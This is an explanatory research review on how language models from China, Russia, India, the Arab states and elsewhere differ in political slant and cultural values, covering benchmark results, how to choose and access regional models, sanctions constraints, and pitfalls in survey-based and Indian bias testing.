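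| Model and subject | Slanted answers in English | Slanted answers in Russian or Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 on Russia | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o on Russia | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3 on China | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4o on China | 4 | 9 |

Qwen3 gave 19 slanted answers about China in Chinese, and GigaChat 3 gave three about Russia in Russian. GigaChat 3 did no worse on Russia than the baseline, GPT-4o, so this check provides little evidence of a slant from its Russian developer. GPT-4o gave nine slanted answers about China in Chinese and three about Russia in Russian, which suggests that the two sets of questions were not equally difficult or that Claude judged them differently. Even so, Qwen3 gave about twice as many slanted answers as GPT-4o in Chinese and almost five times as many in English.

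Claude both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so any blind spot would affect both steps. The count also leaves out refusals. GigaChat 3 refused twice in English and three times in Russian. Another 21 questions could change the Russian result considerably, but would be unlikely to erase a gap as large as the one for Qwen3. The GigaChat result applies only to the downloaded preview model, which may answer differently from the service that Russians use.

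### How political answers differ from moral ones

The political tests qualify the survey finding without contradicting it. Chinese models can rate divorce or homosexuality much as American models do and still portray a Hong Kong activist very differently. A researcher who relied on the moral surveys alone would miss the largest differences in the Ghent study, which concern people who matter to the Chinese government. On such subjects, a developer in China has the strongest legal reasons to control what its model writes.

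The results for Qwen models depended heavily on the task. In the Ghent study, Qwen 2.5 was the internationally minded Chinese model. When Salnikov and colleagues asked in English, it chose the American statement slightly more often than the Chinese one, but a smaller version strongly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's invented incidents. The next generation, Qwen3, gave slanted answers to 19 of 21 sensitive questions.

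This may be partly because Bladon and Bent named the countries in the incidents, while the basic version of the test on historical disputes hid them. But when Salnikov and colleagues named the countries, Qwen still didn't favour China and mostly called both statements equally correct. Model size and the answer options may matter too. None of these tests alone is enough to call Qwen pro-Chinese or neutral.

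The evidence of a developer's influence is weaker for Russia than for China. The Ghent study found a moderate difference in the expected direction, but GigaChat-Max favoured American positions in English and GigaChat 3 resembled GPT-4o. One possible reason is that Russian developers intervene less in political answers, or intervene mainly with filters outside the model, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

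### Tests of newer models

More recent studies, which measure different things, confirm that models still treat countries unequally. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models from the United States, France and China, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. They wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law and asked each model to classify the act, rate its severity and defend each side. They then swapped the aggressor and victim, kept all other facts the same, and compared the answers. For example, if Russia attacks Ukraine in one version, Ukraine attacks Russia in the other.

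Claude Opus 4.5 scored the differences between paired answers from 0 to 15. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the score for fictional countries and for pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension, with the increase ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models.

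Two of the three Chinese models had the highest total scores, 4.96 and 4.95. The smaller of two OpenAI models came third with 4.53, ahead of the remaining Chinese model. The larger OpenAI model had the lowest score, 2.87, so a developer's country cannot explain the whole ranking. The score measures how unevenly a model treats two countries, whichever it favours, so a high score for a Chinese model does not mean that it sides with China.

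*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) does measure direction. It compares country rankings based on the answers of four models (from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) with a reference ranking meant to be unbiased. In at least six of seven topic categories, each model ranked the United States higher than the reference did and China lower. This included Alibaba's Qwen3, which had defended the Chinese government's position on almost every question in the informal check. A model can apparently follow the official line on sensitive subjects and still rank its developer's country low on others.

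Neither of these newer panels includes a Russian or Arab model, so they cannot show whether the Ghent results for YandexGPT, Jais or Silma, all from late 2024, also apply to the models that have replaced them.

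## Choosing regional models and getting access to them

A researcher checking whether the Ghent results still hold needs current Russian and Arab models, but the easiest ones to run may be unsuitable. It helps to decide which claim the study should support before looking at models, because the claim determines how many developers to include and whether to test downloaded weights or the apps people use.

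### Start from the claim

Testing the claim that language models in general give high ratings to avoiding harm requires a panel of models from many developers that use different training data and operate under different governments. Each developer counts as one case, so using ten versions of GPT instead of one would add almost no evidence.

To support a claim about Russian models in general, a researcher needs to test models from several Russian developers and compare them with models of similar size and age from elsewhere. Results from a single Russian model, such as GigaChat, support conclusions only about that model.

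What Indians read when they ask a chatbot for advice depends on which services they use. If most use ChatGPT or Gemini, the right set of models to study may not include any Indian ones.

Some researchers want to study "sovereign" models, a term that governments and companies use for national alternatives to American ones. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, found no agreed definition and settled on three criteria: the developer is mainly domestic and usually tied to national AI policy or public funding; the training data reflects the country's language and culture; and the model is presented as a national alternative. Thailand's Typhoon qualifies, although its developer built it on Meta's Llama 3.

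A national model isn't necessarily the most accurate on questions about its own country. Chae and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice questions from sources such as school exams and citizenship tests. GPT-4o answered 88 per cent of the Korean questions correctly, while HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, answered 72 per cent correctly. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o beat Typhoon by 27 percentage points. The Typhoon model had only 8 billion parameters, so size probably explains part of that gap.

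### Candidates in December 2026

The table lists the main model families, with sizes in billions of parameters. "Own" means the developer did the pre-training itself, and a dash marks a detail to check with the developer. The Chinese and Russian rows are mostly from autumn 2026. For any version from 2025 or earlier, it is worth checking the developer's page for a successor.

| Country | Family (developer) | Version | Size | Base model | Access |
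|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | 35 | Own | Weights |
| China | Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 2,400 | Own | API |
| China | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017, October 2026 | 552 | Own | Weights |
| China | Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K3.1 Pro, 2026 | – | – | – |
| China | GLM (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3, 2026 | – | – | – |
| China | Ernie (Baidu) | Ernie 4.5, 2025 | up to 424 | Own | Weights, API |
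| Russia | GigaChat (Sber) | GigaChat 4, November 2026 | – | – | Weights, API, app |
| Russia | GigaChat (Sber) | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, July 2026 | 432 | Own | Weights |
| Russia | GigaChat (Sber) | GigaChat 3.1, small version, 2026 | 10 | Own | Weights |
| Russia | Alice AI (Yandex) | Foundation LLM, September 2026 | 80 | Own | Weights, pre-trained only |
| Russia | YandexGPT (Yandex) | YandexGPT 5 Lite, 2025 | 8 | Own | Weights |
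| Russia | Vikhr | Vikhr Nemo, 2024 | 12 | Mistral Nemo | Weights |
| India | Sarvam | Sarvam 30B, 2026 | 30 | Own | Weights |
| India | Sarvam | Sarvam-M, 2025 | 24 | Mistral Small | Weights |
| India | Krutrim | Krutrim-2, 2025 | 12 | Mistral Nemo | Weights |
| India | BharatGen | Param-1, 2025 | 3 | Own | Weights |
| UAE | Jais (G42) | Jais 2, 2025 | 8 and 70 | Own | Weights |
| UAE | Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | Falcon-H1, 2025 | 0.5 to 34 | Own | Weights |
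| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM (national data authority) | ALLaM 7B preview, 2025 | 7 | Own | Weights |
| Qatar | Fanar (Qatar Computing Research Institute) | Fanar-1, 2025 | 9 | Gemma 2 | Weights |
| South Korea | EXAONE (LG) | EXAONE 4.0, 2025 | 32 | Own | Weights |
| Singapore | SEA-LION (AI Singapore) | SEA-LION v4, 2025 | 27 | Gemma 3 | Weights |
| South Africa | InkubaLM (Lelapa AI) | InkubaLM, 2024 | 0.4 | Own | Weights |
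| Brazil | Sabiá (Maritaca AI) | Sabiá-7B, 2023 | 7 | Llama | Weights |

Qwen is no longer an entirely open family. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba had kept its new flagship closed, unlike earlier ones. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B under a licence that allows commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Anyone who tests a downloaded copy of "Qwen4" today is therefore testing the small model. DeepSeek may also keep its most capable model closed, since TechNode reported in December that the company had set safety conditions for releasing that model's weights.

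The entries for Kimi and GLM come from comparisons by their competitors. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) names Kimi K3.1 Pro as a rival to Qwen4-Max, and Sber compared its new model with GLM-5.3.

Russian models are much easier to obtain than they were when the Ghent team did its work. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reported that Sber presented GigaChat 4 and a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, on 26 November. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), which carries Sber's announcement, reports that GigaChat 4 has an MIT licence. In Sber's tests of Russian dialogue, GigaChat 4 scored 86 points and Qwen 3.5 scored 82. Researchers may now have a practical reason to prefer an open Russian model to Qwen, as they had little reason to do so two years earlier, though Alibaba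 has since moved on to Qwen4.

Yandex's newest open model is less useful for a questionnaire. The publisher Open Systems (2026) describes Alice AI Foundation LLM as a version straight from pre-training, with an Apache 2.0 licence, so it continues text and has not been trained to answer as an assistant. A researcher could compare the probabilities it gives to different answers, as Bladon and Bent did with similar models, but this would not show what users of Yandex's assistant see.

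Models from African and Latin American developers are the weakest candidates. InkubaLM has fewer than half a billion parameters, so it may fail a questionnaire because it cannot follow the instructions. Its answers would then tell us little about its values.

### Whose model is underneath

Several models in the table were built from other developers' models, and so were some in the Ghent study. Vikhr Nemo, one of the study's three Russian models, was built from a model by the French company Mistral, and Silma, one of its two Arab models, was built from Google's Gemma. Pre-training by an Arab developer therefore cannot explain Silma's place at the nationalist end of the map.

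Two models with the same base model are not independent cases, because whatever the base model learned in pre-training can turn up in both. Suppose the answers of any two such models have a correlation of $\rho$ across the kinds of developer being studied. A group of $n$ of them then carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. If $\rho$ were .5, four models would be worth 1.6 independent ones and ten would be worth 1.8. However many the researcher added, the total would never reach 2. The value of .5 is only an illustration, and the true figure probably differs between questions.

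A shared base model can also make two countries look more alike than they are. The Russian model T-pro 2.0 is built on Qwen3, and its developers' public demo shows its answers beside those of Qwen3-32B by default (*T-pro 2.0*, 2025). If a study used T-pro to represent Russia and Qwen to represent China, similar answers might only reflect the shared base model. The same is true of models from Ruadapt, a project that adapts existing models to Russian and has produced several versions of Qwen2.5.

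A model's name sometimes includes its base model, as in RuadaptQwen2.5. Otherwise, the technical report may name it, or the model card, the page of documentation that comes with the weights. Hugging Face also has a tag for the base model, which Lambert and Brand used to trace which models were built on which. Uploaders supply the tag, so its absence does not prove that a developer trained a model from scratch.

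Technical similarity between two models doesn't prove that one was built from the other. *YandexGPT (language model)*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists YandexGPT 5 Lite as "Llama-compatible", which means software written for Llama can run it. The label doesn't establish that Yandex started from Meta's weights.

Even models from one brand can have different origins. According to the catalogue page *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, Yandex started the Alice AI LLM in its assistant from open-source weights and then trained it extensively. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* that Yandex trained the 80-billion-parameter Foundation LLM without anyone else's weights. Russian developers can also build on each other's models. The *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite* covers models that outsiders built on Yandex's weights, including one from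 Vikhr, so a panel with both YandexGPT 5 Lite and the Vikhr model would contain fewer than two independent Russian cases.

Adapted models are still useful, because comparing one with its base model is a good way to find out what the second developer changed. But a study should not count an adapted model as adding another country to its sample.

### Four routes to a model

The same model can give different answers depending on how the researcher reaches it.

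| Route | What it reveals | What it hides or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | What training put into the model, in a form that others can test again | The provider's filters and system prompt |
| Third-party host | Roughly the same, without the hardware | Compression, filters or settings that the host may not publish |
| Developer's API | The model as businesses receive it, sometimes with filters | Which version answered, if the developer changes it |
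| Consumer app | What ordinary users see | The system prompt, and any effect of web search or stored conversations |

Downloading is the best route for studying the effects of training. The main constraint is memory, which a researcher can estimate before downloading anything:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \text{parameters in billions}\times\frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's weights take up 432 gigabytes at 8 bits, so they would fit on the 564-gigabyte machine that Dong and colleagues used. Sber's page on Hugging Face, ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*, offers the main version, the version from before post-training, and checkpoints saved during training. Few other developers of large models publish as much. The page showed 552 downloads for the main version and 8 for the checkpoints.

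Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, which makes it fast, but all 35 billion still have to be in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 18 gigabytes, and some additional components take up more. The small GigaChat 3.1 needs about 5 gigabytes. ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B GGUF* gives instructions for running it with llama.cpp, a free program that works on ordinary computers. Compression to 4 bits can change some answers, so it is worth comparing at least one model's results with and without compression.

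Third-party hosts let researchers run models without their own hardware, but may serve a modified copy. Buyl and colleagues list "LLaMA 3.1 Instruct Turbo" and "Qwen 2.5 Instruct Turbo" among their models. "Turbo" is the hosting company's label for a faster, compressed version, so someone who downloads the original weights is running a slightly different model.

A developer's API is closer to the commercial product, but the developer decides which model each name refers to. In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) gave four days' notice that it would redirect all requests for V4-Pro to a different model, V4.1-Flash, until a new Pro version was ready. A researcher who ran half a questionnaire on 13 September and the other half on 15 September would have tested two models under one name. In October, DeepSeek published new weights under a separate name, V4.1-Flash-1017.

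Researchers can see what most users get only by testing the app, which may run a model that nobody can download. In 2025, Sber's researchers released the weights of early GigaChat models, but the public web demonstration ran the closed GigaChat Max, limited the length of messages, and moved to new versions as they came out (*GigaChat Family*, 2025). Apps rarely let a researcher control randomness or remove the system prompt, and many forbid automated questioning, so a small sample typed in by hand may be the only practical option.

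### Accounts, payments and sanctions

Some Russian and Chinese services ask for a local telephone number, a verified identity or a domestic bank card. The GigaChat API has also required a security certificate from Russia's digital ministry, which most computers outside the country do not accept by default. These rules change often and may differ between a company's domestic and international platforms. It is best to open every account and get one answer from each model before announcing the panel of models. Borrowing someone else's account may break the provider's terms, and other researchers could not repeat the study that way.

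Even a two-dollar payment to a Russian service can be a legal problem. The US Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April 2022 under Executive Order 14024, which bars people in the United States from providing funds, goods or services to a blocked company or receiving them from one. Even a free account with Sber could therefore be prohibited for an American university.

US sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", but the Treasury has generally applied the exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction. Published weights seem to fit that description better than answers generated on request. This is only an inference, and a university's lawyers should decide whether the exemption applies.

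The European Union added Sberbank to its asset-freeze list in July 2022. Council Regulation 269/2014, which governs the list, forbids making funds or economic resources available to listed companies, directly or indirectly, so paying for Sberbank's GigaChat API appears to be banned. Downloading the free GigaChat weights from Hugging Face, an American company, sends no money to Sberbank.

Yandex does not appear in those two listings, but sanctions could still apply to it. The US rules also cover any company in which blocked persons together own at least half, and the EU has a similar rule on ownership and control. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024, so older advice may be based on its previous ownership. Both authorities publish searchable lists, which researchers should check shortly before the study begins.

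Chinese models raise fewer problems of this kind. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that a US order in October restricted DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. The order matters more to a government agency than to a university using its own money. In the same month, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. The proposal was not yet law. Researchers who depend on Chinese weights can guard against losing access by keeping a copy.

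### What to write down

Most papers do not identify closed models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work. Dong and colleagues found an exact version in only 14 per cent of 56,359 mentions. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from the three large American providers had already been shut down. They also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None of the studies could be reproduced in full.

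Dong and colleagues propose a checklist with five items: the exact version, the access platform, whether the provider plans to retire the model, how others could repeat the work after that, and the cost. A comparison of countries needs a few more. This is how a record for one model might look:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer and headquarters | Sber, Russia |
| Exact name | GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B |
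| Base model and evidence for it | Own, according to the developer |
| Route | Weights from Hugging Face, run with llama.cpp |
| Precision | 4 bits (Q4_K_M) |
| Dates | First and last day of questioning |
| Prompts | Full text in each language, including any system prompt |
| Settings | Randomness, maximum answer length, reasoning on or off |
| Raw answers | Every reply, before any cleaning or scoring |

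Reasoning settings are easy to overlook, but they could produce what looks like a difference between countries if one model reasons at length before choosing a number and another answers immediately. Qwen4-35B-A3B has four levels of reasoning effort and can also run without reasoning, while GigaChat 4 combines instant answers and reasoning in one model.

Researchers using an API should save the model name returned with each answer and the time, as well as the name they requested, because a requested name can later point to a newer model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-flash" is one such name.

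Even careful studies do not always identify the exact version of every model they test. Buyl and colleagues give the full version number of GigaChat Max (1.0.26.20) and a date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they list only "GPT 4o", a name OpenAI has used for several versions.

### A panel of twelve

Suppose a doctoral student has about 50 dollars and wants to know whether open models from Russian, Indian and Arab developers lean towards American survey answers as the Chinese ones did. Haslett and colleagues' design can be reused, with 6,600 short answers per model. The student should choose chat versions throughout and models of similar size where possible. This panel would be reasonable:

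| Model | Country | Size | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | United States | 31 | Close in size to the Qwen and Sarvam models |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | United States | 20 | Open weights from the most studied developer |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | United States | 8 | Close in size to the small Russian and Arab models |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | China | 35 | Newest open model in the most downloaded family |
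| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | China | 552 | Cheap check on whether a much larger model differs |
| Hunyuan 7B (Tencent) | China | 7 | Far from DeepSeek in Zhang and colleagues' comparison |
| GigaChat 3.1 10B (Sber) | Russia | 10 | Runs locally, with no account or payment to Sber |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite (Yandex) | Russia | 8 | Second Russian developer |
| Sarvam 30B | India | 30 | Indian developer that did its own pre-training |
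| Krutrim-2 | India | 12 | Second Indian developer, also in Agarwal and colleagues' study |
| Jais 2 8B (G42) | UAE | 8 | Successor to a model in the Ghent study |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 7 | Second Arab developer, without a foreign base model |

GigaChat 4 37B would match Qwen and Sarvam better, and the student should use it instead if Sber has released its weights. The panel excludes Fanar and Vikhr Nemo because they are built on foreign base models. Krutrim-2 is too, but it is included because no other model in the panel comes from Mistral. The student should still describe it as an Indian adaptation of a French model.

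Eleven of the twelve models, stored at 4 bits per parameter, can run on one rented graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. If the processor costs a dollar an hour and each model needs three hours, running all eleven costs 33 dollars.

DeepSeek's model is too large for that machine, so the student would use the API. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices of 15 cents per million new input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. If each question takes 300 tokens and each answer 10, all 6,600 answers cost about 34 cents. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the total is about $4.30. The whole panel therefore costs less than $40, not counting translation or the student's time.

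The panel could show that the American lean also appears in some Russian, Indian and Arab models, or that it does not. It would be weak evidence about the average model from any of these regions. Imagine that developers within a region typically differ by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The average of two developers would then have a standard error of

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.21$$

and the difference between two such regional averages would have a standard error of 0.3. Only a gap of about 0.6 points or more would stand out, which is large for a scale of this kind.

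The results would also be weak evidence of what people in Moscow or Delhi see in their apps, because eleven of the models run without the provider's filters and system prompt. They would not cover the strongest closed models, such as Qwen4-Max or the current versions of Claude and GPT. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the Qwen model from December 2026, so age could also explain some differences. The selection has no models from South Korea, South-East Asia, Africa or Latin America. Adding South Korea's EXAONE would be the easiest first step, since LG did its own pre-training and the 32-billion-parameter version fits on the same machine.

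## Choosing the questions and the people to compare with

Researchers have to decide what to ask the models and which people's answers to compare with theirs. The questions can come from an international survey, such as the World Values Survey, or from a test built for the country being studied.

A survey suits claims about which population a model's answers resemble, because people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions. But questions that work in every country leave out subjects that matter in only one. None of the 19 acts in the comparison by Haslett and colleagues involves caste, so the results can't show how a model treats Dalits, the communities at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. An Indian test can cover caste, but it usually has no human answers to compare with, and comparing a score on it with a score on a Korean test is of little use. Researchers need both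 kinds of question to find out whether a model answers as Indians do and also treats them fairly.

### Doubts about the surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) is carefully designed. Zhou and colleagues note that its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, used stratified random sampling, which divides a population into groups and draws people at random from each. They add that the survey represents a country's mainstream views, but not all of its views.

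Using the WVS to test language models raises other doubts. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) points out that models have very probably seen the survey's questions, its published results and reports on its use for testing models. The paper also cites a 2016 warning by Alemán and Woods that, outside rich post-industrial democracies, the survey's value scales may not measure the same thing in every country. If so, a model's distance from Egyptians and its distance from Swedes are not strictly comparable.

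One remedy is to repeat the analysis on a second survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) did this with the International Social Survey Programme, which covers different topics, and found the same main inequalities between countries. Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey, which covers only European countries and Israel, so it can't be used to check results for India or the Arab countries.

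### When noise is larger than the differences between models

Models can give unstable answers even to good questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* examined this in 12 models from American, European and Chinese developers and one Saudi–Chinese project. The researchers asked the models ten survey questions, on subjects such as trust, God and abortion, and used the answers to place each model on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map arranges countries by how secular their people are and by how much they value self-expression over economic and physical security.

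Ten models could be placed on the map, all in the self-expressive half, where most Western countries lie. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused the question about national pride. As an illustration, the researchers filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the middle of the scale, which put the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries. They do not treat this as a valid position, and the observation that AceGPT is not close to any Arab country depends on the filled-in answer.

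To measure noise, the researchers repeated each question ten times under one prompt, then asked it under 30 different system prompts. These had a neutral, friendly or combative tone and described the model as, for example, "an average human being" or "a typical person". For model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated

$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

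where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the repeated runs, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs. Larger and more expensive models were not always more stable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of ten questions, compared with two for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other, but moved the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by at most 0.11.

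The denominator, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, measures differences between models, so it shrinks if models from everywhere give similar answers. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt that one model is more Western than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that models in general lean towards Western populations, because for that claim the noise should be compared with the differences between countries. The models' positions also cast doubt on claims that one model is more Western than another, since GPT-4o is about 3 units from GPT-4o-mini but less than 1 unit from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

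Newer models also change their answers. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 per cent of questions, GPT-5.5 on 54 per cent and DeepSeek V4 on only 15 per cent. On average, about five of DeepSeek V4's 20 answers to a question differed from its most common one, so a study that asked it each question once would record a fair number of answers it does not usually give.

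### When the format decides the answer

Changes that should be irrelevant can also shift the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether they asked for a number or the words of the option. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the average answers across the 15 countries in their data, which was .114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

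They also had the models compare job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating caused the largest shift, which was on the dimension of long-term versus short-term outlook. This is a good reason to record each model's reasoning settings and match them if possible.

A single answer option can matter just as much. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country, based on choices that offered no neutral answer. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint and found a similar hierarchy. On a five-point scale with a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair, which shows that the hierarchy was partly a product of the question. The comparison does not show which result is closer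 to how the model behaves in use, because a midpoint can hide a leaning that would appear when the model has to choose, such as when ranking applications for aid.

Results on a few subjects are also a poor guide to results on others. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance, in both human data and the models' answers. A model that answers like Americans about sex and child-rearing could easily differ from them about authority or money.

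All five models came from Western developers, and the 15 countries do not include China, so the study cannot show whether regional models are more or less sensitive to format.

### Checks for a survey study

Each of these problems has a fairly simple check:

| Check | What to do | Problem it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ask each item under at least three system prompts | Answers that depend on tone or phrasing |
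| Reordered options | Run each scale in both directions | A habit of choosing the first option or a low number |
| Repeated runs | Ask every version at least ten times | Chance variation |
| Neutral option | Ask forced choices with and without one | Preferences that appear only when the model has to choose |
| Open answers | Let the model answer some items in its own words, and use at least two judges | Positions that appear only on a rating scale |

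The main version of each question should keep the survey's own wording. *Measurement Validity* at first rephrased the question about God because AceGPT often refused the original. The rephrased question was the noisiest in the test, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered the ratio to 0.95.

The first three checks need not require more than the 6,600 answers per model in Haslett and colleagues' design. A researcher could drop the assigned nationalities, which made little difference, and ask the same 55 items ten times in each combination of two languages, three system prompts and two orders, for the same total. A difference between Russian and American models would deserve confidence only if it had the same direction in all six combinations of prompt and order. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design in advance, so that nobody can choose the most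 striking version afterwards.

### Knowledge, bias and agreement

Local tests measure at least three things that are easy to confuse. To test knowledge, researchers might ask a model which surnames are common among Baniyas, an Indian trading caste. To test bias, they might describe two people with different surnames and ask which cares more about profit, when the text gives no clue. To test agreement, they might ask whether parents should accept a marriage between castes, then compare the model's answer with what Indians say.

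A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. It has to know that Agarwal is a Baniya name before it can apply the stereotype about Baniyas to someone called Agarwal, so a model that doesn't know this can appear fair. If a prejudice is common in a population, a model that agrees with the population's answers will reproduce it and so be less fair.

### Indian tests of bias

*BharatBBQ*, by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, adapts BBQ, an American test of stereotypes. The possible answers to each question are a member of the stereotyped group, a member of another group, and "unknown". In one item, a person from Tamil Nadu and a person from Uttar Pradesh are both invited to speak at an exhibition, and the model has to say who is more likely to have spoken in Hindi. The correct answer is "unknown" unless a longer version of the text gives the answer.

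The researchers removed stereotypes that are uncommon in India, such as those about Jewish people and greed, and wrote 139 new templates, many of them about caste and region. They took stereotypes from earlier research and from 241 responses to an open form, using only the form ideas that at least three people had mentioned. They then looked for news or research articles that confirmed each one. The test has 49,108 examples in each of eight languages. The researchers wrote the examples in English and translated them by machine, and people corrected translations that had changed the meaning. The Tamil version may therefore lack stereotypes that depend on Tamil wording.

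The table extends the earlier Tamil comparison of Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-M to all eight languages, under the same conditions. The score is the share of questions on which the model wrongly made the choice that fits the stereotype, so lower is better.

| Language | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|
| English | .34 | .27 |
| Hindi | .32 | .22 |
| Marathi | .36 | .17 |
| Telugu | .40 | .21 |
| Tamil | .39 | .17 |
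| Odia | .41 | .27 |
| Bengali | .36 | .22 |
| Assamese | .33 | .21 |

Sarvam-M did better in all eight languages, but this is weak evidence that Sarvam became better at removing prejudice. Sarvam-1 averages .36, close to the roughly .33 that a model would score by picking at random among the three options, and its low accuracy also suggests that it often guessed. Sarvam-1 has about 2 billion parameters, while Sarvam-M has 24 billion and is built on a French model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from understanding the questions better.

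The comparison with the American test, BBQ, is more useful for choosing questions. One BharatBBQ measure is the share of stereotyped choices minus the share of non-stereotyped ones. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Sarvam-1 scored between 0 and .04 in every category. On the Indian version, its scores in the same categories ranged from −.35 for physical appearance to .28 for nationality. The researchers suspect that the model had seen BBQ in training. Random guessing would also produce scores near zero, because stereotyped and non-stereotyped choices would cancel out. Either way, a researcher who used only BBQ would have missed the biases that appeared on the Indian version.

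*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers far more groups: 24 castes, 12 religions and sects, 30 regional identities and 19 tribes. The researchers chose more than 1,800 topics with help from sociologists and turned them into about 20,000 scenarios. In some, the model chooses the more plausible of two events that are identical except for the group involved. In others, it picks the culprit or the hero of an unresolved story, or writes advice for a member of one group. The researchers then compared how often a model chose each group in good and in bad situations.

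Groups such as Dalits and Biharis did worse in bad situations than in good ones, while Brahmins did better. When the models judged which of two crime stories was more plausible, they chose the Dalit version nearly 70 per cent of the time and the Brahmin version less than 35 per cent. They linked Dalits with stereotypes about them in about 72 per cent of cases and Brahmins in about 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random answers. Rates were lower for tribes, which Nawale and colleagues attribute to the models being trained on little text about them, so the lower rates are probably not a sign of fairness.

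All 14 models in this large Indian test came from Meta, Google, OpenAI or Mistral, so it has no results for Indian models. Its results also depend on which answers the models can choose from, a weakness it shares with the international surveys. In a smaller trial, the models chose a group less often when the researchers added "none of the above" as an option.

### A test with five questions per task

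India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published *Inspect India Evals* in July 2026. It has six parts, including academic questions in 16 languages, a bias test also called BharatBBQ, and a test of cultural knowledge. Sarvam-M scored 60 per cent on cultural knowledge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 30 per cent, and Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each scored 20 per cent.

That lead is too uncertain to support a ranking. This first trial used only five questions per task (five per language in the academic part), and even the difference between the best and the worst model on culture could easily be due to chance (p = .222). A small Llama model was the only judge. The culture questions are also narrower than "culture" suggests. They cover the constitution, health policy, history, farm support and state government, so they mostly test civic knowledge rather than knowledge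 of customs such as weddings and festivals.

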